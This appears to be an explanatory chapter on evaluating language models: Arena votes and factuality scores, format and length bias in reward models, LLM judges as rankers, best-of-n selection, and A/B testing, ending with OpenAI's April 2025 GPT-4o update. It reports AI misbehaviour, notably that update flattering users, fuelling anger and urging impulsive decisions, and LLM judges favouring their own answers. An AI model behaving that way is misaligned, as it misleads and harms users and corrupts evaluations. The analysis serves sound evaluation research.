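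Three LLM judges then evaluated 500 of the same comparisons. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The human voters had chosen the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one case involving survival times, the voter preferred the report with the better charts. All three judges chose the other report, and two praised it for accounting for subjects whose outcome was still unknown and for not treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

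The 15 votes out of 37 suggest that correctness had little influence on these voters when the less correct report had more charts. They don't show that people prefer incorrect reports, because a split that close could be chance. The LLM judges tended to choose the more correct report, but this is less surprising because they had also decided which report was more correct. Together with Soumik's results, the votes suggest that neither people nor LLM judges are reliably less swayed by presentation than the other. In DSArena, people chose the report with more figures 70% of the time and the judges 57%, but the judges had the stronger preference for formatted text.

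Arena now tries to measure errors directly with a factuality ranking, launched on 14 July according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena takes a random sample of battles, and software splits both answers into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. It would keep a claim about a president's age, but not one about whether the president is doing a good job. Search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates on claims whose truth it has already established. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole and beats one whose claims are false on the whole.

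One set of scores then has to fit both the votes and the factuality results. Apart from a small penalty on extreme scores, the regression minimises

$$(1 - w)\, L_{\text{votes}} + w\, L_{\text{facts}}$$

where each L measures how badly the scores predict one kind of result, and w is 25% by default. For closely matched models, this works out roughly as a weighted average. A model that is 40 points ahead on votes and 60 behind on facts would end up about 15 ahead.

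Arena has checked more than 2 million claims. In ordinary text battles, responses made five claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of responses with five claims would contain a false claim. As the weight on facts increases, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or hold steady, Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. A model's factuality score has only a weak positive correlation with its score from votes, so votes are a poor guide to which models get facts right.

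Users have to switch on the factuality ranking. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena calls the checking "very pedantic" and points out that the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make none, which is why the votes keep most of the weight. Averaging is a bigger weakness, because a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date, and a model could offset one serious error with nine easy true claims. Still, the method has an advantage over style control, because it penalises a well-formatted answer only if something in it is false.

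### Format bias in reward models

Arena can make all these adjustments because it keeps the votes. If its operators decide that length deserves less credit, they can refit the scores and publish the old and new versions together. A developer who finds the same bias in a reward model may already have used it to train another model. Correcting the reward model doesn't change the trained model's behavior, so the developer has to retrain that model.

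Reward models can also turn a mild preference into a rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the data behind four widely used reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that share corresponds to a score gap of about 0.64 (ln(0.655/0.345)). A reward model with this gap will score the list higher every time two answers are otherwise equal, although about a third of raters would have chosen the other answer. In the tests with rewritten answers, models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time.

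Training can then exaggerate the preference further. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out the standard formula for the model that training aims at,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π is the probability of a response, r is its reward, and β controls how closely the trained model has to stay to its starting point. With β at 0.2, a gap of 0.64 multiplies the odds of writing a list by e^3.2, or about 25. A model that used lists in half of its answers would end up using them in 96%.

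In some cases the reward models favored features that people didn't, rather than exaggerating a human preference. On the rewritten pairs, the features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with the reward model's (+0.36). Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

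The obvious remedy is to change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the exaggerated version is the rejected one. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and cut the average gap between the models' and people's preference for the features from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. Deleting biased examples seems to work less well. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained on deliberately skewed data preferred bold versions 89% of the time and list versions 92.5%. Filtering the data removed only part of the bias and made the model substantially worse on RewardBench, while the paper's own method brought both figures close to 50%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*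 (2026) instead corrects the reward model during scoring for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

50% may not be the right target. If readers find lists easier to use, a reward model with no preference for lists undervalues them. Corrections for length can overshoot in a more harmful way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length bias in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. An older model favoured long answers, while newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, could score a short wrong answer above a correct one.

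Some tests would miss this kind of overshoot. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of arena votes in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would get every pair wrong, so the test is good at exposing the usual bias. But a model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. A balanced test would also need pairs in which the voter preferred the longer answer.

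A correction can also fix the bias it targets but cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. Under the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also became more confident, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. The same training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence. A likely reason is that cutting words discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers as confident ones. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have thought the correction worked.

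Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish it from a real improvement, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends partly on which model the developer trains, and that model will write responses outside the set. They also re-examined a published length correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole benchmark. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of those four the link with length was stronger than before. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend testing each correction by optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward,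 then measuring how the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of their responses change.

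## When good model rankings and good response choices come apart

A judge's preference for bold text distorts a ranking if it favours one model in every comparison, but not if it helps all models equally. The same is true of the judge's other mistakes, so its accuracy on single comparisons is a poor guide to how well it ranks models.

Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60% of battles. An LLM judge agrees with them only 60% of the time, and its mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer. It gives A the win in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of battles. In general, a judge that is right with probability a turns a true win rate of p into an observed win rate of q, where

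$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a - 1)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If a is above one half, q and p are on the same side of one half, so A stays ahead. The mistakes shrink A's lead over an even split from ten percentage points to two. By the rule for win rates, detecting that lead takes 2,400 verdicts instead of 96, but a program can easily supply that many.

A judge that is right 95% of the time can still rank the two models wrongly if its mistakes always favour B. If A truly wins 51 of every 100 battles, the judge wrongly awards five of those wins to B, so A's measured win rate falls to 46%. The 60% judge ranks the models correctly, even though it is nearly useless for choosing between two individual answers.

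### Testing judges as rankers

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 48 judges rank whole models. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 came from prompting ten LLMs to judge in four ways: giving a score out of 100, giving a verbal grade, saying yes or no to whether the answer was good, and comparing the answer with one from an old version of GPT-4. Every judge assessed 63 models' answers to the same 500 prompts. The paper then compared each judge's ranking with Chatbot Arena's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

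The best judge reached 0.83, and some small reward models did about as well as much larger LLMs. How an LLM was asked for its judgment mattered nearly as much as which LLM was used. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests choices between two answers, were not always better at ranking models. The difference between the two tasks may not fully explain this, because developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, and the LLM judges received different instructions in the two tests.

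Gera and colleagues also measured two traits that an accuracy score can't capture. Decisiveness is how far a judge exaggerates the gap between models. When human voters gave the stronger of two models about 80% of the wins, Llama 3.1 405B tended to give it more than 90%. Exaggeration doesn't change the order of the models, and it lets users find the better one from fewer answers. The other trait is bias towards a model, which is the average gap between the win rates a judge gives it and those people give it:

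$$B_A = \text{mean over rivals } C \text{ of } \big[\,W_{\text{judge}}(A, C) - W_{\text{human}}(A, C)\,\big]$$

Here W(A, C) is A's win rate against C. Gera and colleagues adjust the human win rate for the judge's decisiveness. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They underrated a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Decisive judges tended to be better at ranking models (a correlation of 0.55), while judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to be worse at it (−0.56). The two traits were almost unrelated.

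*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison of the two levels because it keeps the prompts, answers and models the same. It used one set of human judgements on pairs of answers to rank LLM judges twice, first by how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred, and then by how well its combined verdicts reproduced the human ranking of models. The two rankings of judges differed substantially.

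Gao and colleagues also found that judges do much worse at ranking closely matched models. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when they counted only pairs of models within roughly 40 arena points of each other. They had already left out pairs that were too close to rank from human votes. High correlations with the arena ranking therefore depend heavily on easy pairs, while developers mostly need help with hard ones, such as two versions of the same model.

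A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and 20th on another. Two judges nearly always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favored answers in one position, so consistency is no evidence of accuracy. Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, a judge that matched 85% of human verdicts had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

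### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

The human ranking in *JuStRank* was based on different prompts from those given to the judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) instead had five LLM judges assess 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025 that people had already voted on. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the judging began. The battles covered nine models and 33 of the 36 possible pairs, and the human voter had picked a winner in each one. Each judge assessed every battle twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result counted as a tie unless the judge chose the same answer both times.

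| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Right conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No clear conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

(The last three columns cover the 23 pairs of models for which human votes showed a statistically significant winner.)

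Han and Kim predicted that agreement would be weak on single battles, with a median kappa below 0.6, but strong on rankings, with a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22 and the median tau was 0.67, so the prediction about rankings failed. A tau of 0.89 means that a judge ordered two of the 36 pairs differently from people. A tau of 0.67 means six pairs, and 0.17 means 15, close to the 18 expected from guessing. A majority vote of all five judges reached a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

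The judges that Kargi and Salinas tested had similarly low kappas, yet they ranked 55 models in much the same order as people did. Nine strong models probably cover a narrower range of quality than 55 assorted ones, which makes them harder to rank. Luna may also be a special case, because it ran with its reasoning turned off. Without Luna, the median tau rises to 0.78, which is still below the prediction.

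Two low-cost judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with voters more than the two larger Claude models did. The larger models' judgments may depend more on correctness and less on presentation than casual voters' judgments do, but Han and Kim didn't test this.

Teams without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. This can expose a bad judge, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove that either is good. Han and Kim tried this check with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, a single judge's conclusions were right 80% of the time, and conclusions shared by two judges were right 90% of the time. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna alone was right on seven of 14 comparisons, but when it agreed with one of the others, they were right on seven of eight. Requiring that agreement left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion.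 Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including one they both got wrong, so checking one against the other didn't improve accuracy.

Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts each judge needed. For each pair of models, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles and looked for the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of samples favoured the model that people preferred overall. The numbers in the table are counts of pairs, out of the 23 in which one model won at least 60% of the human votes.

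| Source of verdicts | 25 were enough | 50 were enough | 100 were enough | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite often needed fewer verdicts than people did, probably because voters differ in taste while a program's preferences stay much the same from one verdict to the next. For the other judges, the last column mixes two problems. More verdicts would eventually reveal the better model if a judge's win rate is just on the right side of 50%, but not if it is on the wrong side.

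### What one vote per battle cannot show

Low kappas such as 0.22 may reflect inconsistent voters as much as poor judges, because Han and Kim compared each verdict with a single visitor's vote. Suppose again that voters pick the better answer 75% of the time. If there are no ties, a judge that was always right would match the vote in 75% of battles, for a kappa of only 0.5. A second human voter would match the first in 62.5% of battles, for a kappa of 0.25.

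Shared disagreements with the voter are equally hard to interpret. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened 3.5% of the time. The judges may share a bias, such as a preference for formatted text. Or the voters may sometimes have chosen the worse answer. If voters were wrong in a quarter of battles, three perfect judges would all disagree with them in that quarter.

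Han and Kim suspect that voters account for much of it, because individual voters' quirks average out when whole models are compared, and in those comparisons the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which model was better. Settling the question would require several votes on the same battle.

### Judges that favour their own answers

If an LLM judge's mistakes favour one model, that model is most likely the judge itself. In September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the same model as judge would choose them in 68%. According to Han and Kim's summary of the analysis, twelve models judged 1,460 battles, and most also favoured sibling models. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

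Some apparent self-preference is incompetence. A judge that can't solve a hard problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't see the error, and might be just as likely to pick the same wrong answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after accounting for judges' errors on hard questions.

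Judges favoring their own company's models also does not explain much of Han and Kim's data. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite scored their own company's models higher than voters did, but Haiku scored other Anthropic models lower. Luna, an OpenAI model, gave its largest bonus to Anthropic's models, at 0.245 on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A rule against judging models from one's own company would not have prevented Luna's bonus to Anthropic, though it would have removed some errors, such as Opus and Sonnet ranking Claude Opus 4 fourth when voters ranked it seventh.

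Self-preference matters much less when a judge chooses among several answers from one model, because a bonus that every answer receives doesn't affect the choice. A judge unfit to rank its own company's models may still be good at picking the best of four answers from any one of them.

### Picking the best of four answers

Developers often use best-of-n, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge chooses which one to use. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from versions of Llama. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many teams would accept.

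Landesberg then measured how much GPT-5's choices improved on picking at random:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best answer} - \text{random choice}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. GPT-5 recovered only 21% of the possible gain. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four.

The explanation lies in what the 0.47 measures. Landesberg splits each score into the average for the prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

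$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and both GPT-5 and the reference score all four low. This agreement raises the overall correlation but can't help anyone choose among the four. Only the deviations can, and their correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore splits into

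$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}} \approx 0.77\, r_{\text{between}} + 0.22\, r_{\text{within}}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. If GPT-5 had ordered the answers to each prompt at random, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

Landesberg illustrates the problem with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is left to chance, and the expected quality is 0.74 instead of 0.90. The judge's scores may still correlate well with true quality overall if it recognises which prompts are easy. In the experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In a subset of 500 prompts, 99% had a tie for first place.

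Including obviously bad answers can hide a judge's weakness. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful answer, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart. Stronger judges do help. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, but every judge's correlation was lower within prompts than overall. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and they may come from a model instead of people, as in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which used the same five sources of answers.

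Calibration helped that study rank models, but it doesn't help choose between responses. A correction that only stretches or compresses the scale leaves the same answer with the highest score. In Landesberg's tests, such corrections raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery.

Landesberg suggests that overall agreement can still be the right check for comparing models. That seems too generous when all the models answer the same prompts, because low scores on a hard prompt then lower every model's average equally. Rankings, like best-of-four choices, therefore depend on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Rankings can be correct even with a weak judge because they average those differences over thousands of prompts, whereas a best-of-four choice depends on the scores for a single prompt.

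### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

One way to reduce ties is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs whose answers it had also scored separately. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in this best-of-two test rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that its separate scores had not shown.

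The improvement may not carry over to larger sets of answers. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg also had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, and this worked worse than scoring. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, while the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery with plain scoring was 80% here but 21% in the main experiment, which suggests that recovery depends heavily on the prompts and reference labels.

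Breaking ties doesn't guarantee better choices. When Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results, the share of prompts with a tie for first place dropped from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

The evidence on model rankings is also mixed. Gera and colleagues got better rankings from numerical scores and verbal grades than from comparisons with a fixed opponent, except when GPT-4o was the judge. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, comparisons worked much better than scores for weaker judges and slightly worse for strong ones. Developers therefore need to try both scores and comparisons with their own judge and task.

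### Rankings by preference and rankings by accuracy

Voters and reference scores can both be wrong about which answer is better. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) avoids this problem by using five benchmarks with known answers. The study removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write their own answers, and ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the replies without access to the correct answers. It compared two replies at a time and chose the one it rated more likely to be correct. On four of the five benchmarks, a Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to these choices disagreed with the ranking by accuracy on only 6% to 9% of model pairs.

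The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b could answer just 4.9% of them itself. Its comparisons still put 80% of pairs in the right order, but only 62% were in the right order when it instead marked each reply as right or wrong. Comparisons beat direct marking for three of the four weak judges tested.

In more than half of the comparisons, both replies were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't determine which was better. Rankings based on these comparisons alone still had an average tau of 0.68 with accuracy, against 0.80 for all comparisons. One reason is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model repeats itself after its final answer instead of stopping. They tested this by adding echo to replies in 500 pairs and having OpenAI's o3 judge them. When both replies were right or both were wrong, o3 chose the first reply 65% of the time if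 neither had added echo, 29% if the first had it and 81% if the second did. When exactly one reply was correct, adding echo made no clear difference.

Echo is more common in wrong answers, so a judge that penalises it will tend to rank the more accurate models higher. But the penalty doesn't help the judge choose between two replies without echo, and removing the echo from a wrong answer doesn't make it right. Echo would also stop being useful for ranking models if developers trained their weaker models to end replies cleanly. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models optimised to win comparisons.

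Correcting for style and self-preference changed Remeli and Hardt's rankings very little. This doesn't show that arena rankings are equally safe, because Remeli and Hardt instructed their judge to look for correctness, whereas arena visitors choose whichever answer they like, and Arena's own factuality scores are only weakly linked to votes. Remeli and Hardt also excluded models whose accuracy was less than one percentage point apart, though they report that this had a limited effect on the results.

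### Matching the check to the use

| | Ranking models | Choosing among responses |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare with human judgements | The order of the models, especially close ones | The order of answers to the same prompt |
| What to measure | Tau on close pairs, and bias towards each model | Within-prompt correlation, ties and recovery |
| What can mislead | Accuracy on single verdicts | Overall correlation, or sets with an obviously bad answer |

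For a leaderboard, people need to vote on some battles involving each model, because a judge that rates eight models fairly may still overrate a ninth. One vote per battle is enough if there are many battles and the voters are typical of the people whose preferences the ranking should reflect.

For best-of-n, it is better to have several people rank the same set of answers, which should be as similar to one another as those the judge will face. Arena battles can't provide this because each has only two answers and one vote. Landesberg estimates that a judge choosing among four answers needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.17 to capture a quarter of the possible gain, 0.42 to capture half and 0.76 to capture three quarters. These thresholds come from one dataset, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere.

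A reward model used in training also has to rank answers to the same prompt correctly. Developers have to test the model trained with it too, as they do with corrections for length.

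## Judging models in deployment: A/B tests, sessions and hands-on testing

Developers can't learn from a reward model's score what the trained model is like to use day to day. People have to use the model for their own purposes, and developers need a way to judge the results. The standard method is the A/B test, which websites were using years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### How an A/B test works

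The developer first randomly assigns some accounts, say 1%, to the new version and another 1% to a comparison group that keeps the old one. Each account stays on its version for the whole test. If each message went to a random version instead, the developer couldn't tell which version led a user to come back the next week, and each version would be replying to conversations that the other had partly written.

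The developer then logs outcomes for every account, such as thumbs up and the number of days on which someone opens the app. For each outcome, the estimated effect of the new version is a difference between two averages:

$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_{\text{new}} - \bar Y_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{new}}^2}{n_{\text{new}}} + \frac{s_{\text{old}}^2}{n_{\text{old}}}}$$

Here Ȳ is the average outcome per account, s its standard deviation and n the number of accounts. Suppose each group has 100,000 accounts, and 40.6% of the group using the new model are still active in the second week, against 40.0% of the group using the old one. The estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. Because accounts are assigned at random, the effect can be estimated by subtracting one average from the other, without a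 model like Bradley-Terry, which arenas need to turn votes into scores.

Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but not the users within each group who choose to react. Suppose each version gives 1,000 answers, and users are happy with 900 of them and unhappy with 100. Unhappy users press thumbs down 10% of the time with either version. Happy users press thumbs up 1% of the time with the old version and 2% of the time with the new one, because it is warmer. The old version gets 9 thumbs up and 10 down, and the new one gets 18 up and 10 down. The approval rate, the share of ratings that are thumbs up, rises from 47% to 64%, even though users are equally satisfied with both versions. A developer who also looked at thumbs down per answer would see that it hadn't changed.

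A model can also do real harm and still get a good test result. If 99% of users become 1 point more satisfied and 1% end up 20 points worse off, the average still rises by about 0.8 points. The data leave out people outside the test, such as the husband of a user whom the model encouraged to leave him. Harm that takes months to develop won't show up in a two-week test. A longer test would help detect slow harm, and separate results for vulnerable users would help detect harm that the average hides, but neither would help with an outcome that nobody thought to log.

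### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of an A/B test that gave a misleading result. The company routinely developed many small changes to training separately, tested each one, and merged the promising ones into a single candidate. The candidate for this update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an added reward based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give in ChatGPT.

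Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering answer and two of the changes each add 0.6. With only one of the changes, the answer still loses 0.4 points, so training discourages flattery and a test of that change shows no problem. With both, the answer gains 0.2 points and training begins to encourage flattery.

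Interactions of this kind explain how the fault arose, but not why OpenAI released the combined model after testing it. The results of offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group who tried the model seemed to like it.

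Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but by OpenAI's account none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to choose between favourable metrics and a few testers' unease, and it relied on the metrics.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

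*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (The New York Times, November 2025) reports, citing employees, that people in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. If that is right, the testers came closer to identifying the fault than OpenAI's own account suggests.

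Judging the whole model was not enough to reveal the flaw. The A/B test compared whole models by whether users liked them, and it favoured the flawed version, just as thumbs ratings of single answers had. The warning came from testers who also judged the whole model, but who had spent a long time with it and had a standard to hold it to. OpenAI describes them as experienced designers who know its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

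Thumbs ratings were also part of the reward in training as well as one of the measures OpenAI looks at in its A/B tests. A model trained to earn more thumbs up will probably earn more from new users too. That result confirms that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the reward was good.

### What a tester's unease is worth

OpenAI's decision was less foolish than it now looks. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of measurements. It also points out that AI researchers build their careers on improving measured scores, so overruling those scores on a gut feeling goes against their instincts. Models that feel slightly strange are also common, and it can be very hard to work out what, if anything, is wrong with them. A company that shelved every model its testers felt uneasy about might release very little.

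Some made-up but plausible figures help to weigh the two kinds of evidence. Suppose 5% of candidate models have a serious flaw of this sort, and testers are uneasy about 80% of the flawed models and 20% of the sound ones. If testers are uneasy about a model, the chance that it is flawed is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A good A/B result is normally reassuring, but users enjoy sycophancy. If 60% of sound models and 80% of sycophantic ones do well with users, a good result raises the chance of a flaw to 22%. That isn't enough to scrap the model, but it easily justifies spending a week on finding out what bothered the testers and building a test for it.

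Lambert also wonders whether the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case the A/B average may have been quite accurate, but the release would still have been a mistake, because better answers to other users don't help a person in crisis.

OpenAI has since changed its launch rules. It can now block a launch over behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and list known limitations in release notes, even for small updates. For some models, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model early and report directly to the company.

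The rule about testers' judgements would have mattered most in April. An alpha phase might have helped less, because volunteers can enjoy flattery as much as anyone and their star ratings would probably have repeated the A/B result. Their written objections would be more useful than ratings.

Hands-on testing is also limited because it depends on a few people, who may not use the model as the public does. Lambert suspects that staff at leading labs miss some problems because they work with carefully written prompts or special versions of the models. OpenAI admits it had not focused on how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A tester who spends the week on code and spreadsheets is unlikely to learn how the model responds to someone who wants to stop taking their medication.

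Software can do a narrow part of hands-on testing. In November 2026 Arena described "Interaction-as-a-Judge", in which an AI agent evaluates an application by operating it. This improved both the evaluations and the applications that models produced. Such an agent can find a button that does nothing, but it is less clear how it would detect that a model had become too nice.

### Judging whole conversations

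A conversation gives evaluators more to judge than a single answer but less than a month of use. Before ChatGPT existed, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods of judging conversations, using paid crowdworkers. In some, the worker rated a single chatbot, either after every reply or at the end. In others, the worker chose between two chatbots, either reply by reply or by comparing two complete conversations.

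No method was best for every pair of chatbots. Comparing reply by reply worked well when the difference was easy to notice in one reply, while comparing complete conversations tended to work better when the difference emerged over several turns. A likely reason is that the reply-by-reply method mixes both chatbots' replies in one conversation. At each turn the worker chooses between a reply from each chatbot, and the chosen reply is added to the conversation. A pattern that develops over a chatbot's own replies, such as returning to the same topic every third turn, may therefore not appear.

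Rating single replies and rating whole conversations can also produce different results. Suppose a pupil asks for help with an equation. One model gives the solution immediately, and the other asks what the pupil has tried. Someone who rates only the first reply will probably prefer the solution. But after ten turns with the second model, the pupil may be able to solve the next equation alone, and a rating of the whole conversation can take that into account.

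Ratings of whole conversations are hard to compare because no two conversations are alike. With two answers to the same prompt, only the answers differ, but in a conversation the user's messages also start to differ after the first reply. One conversation may go better simply because the user asked easier questions. Researchers can average this out over many conversations, but that requires more reading.

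The choice of rater also matters. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. An outsider who reads the transcript has no reason to enjoy compliments addressed to the user, but usually doesn't know whether the advice worked or what the user left out.

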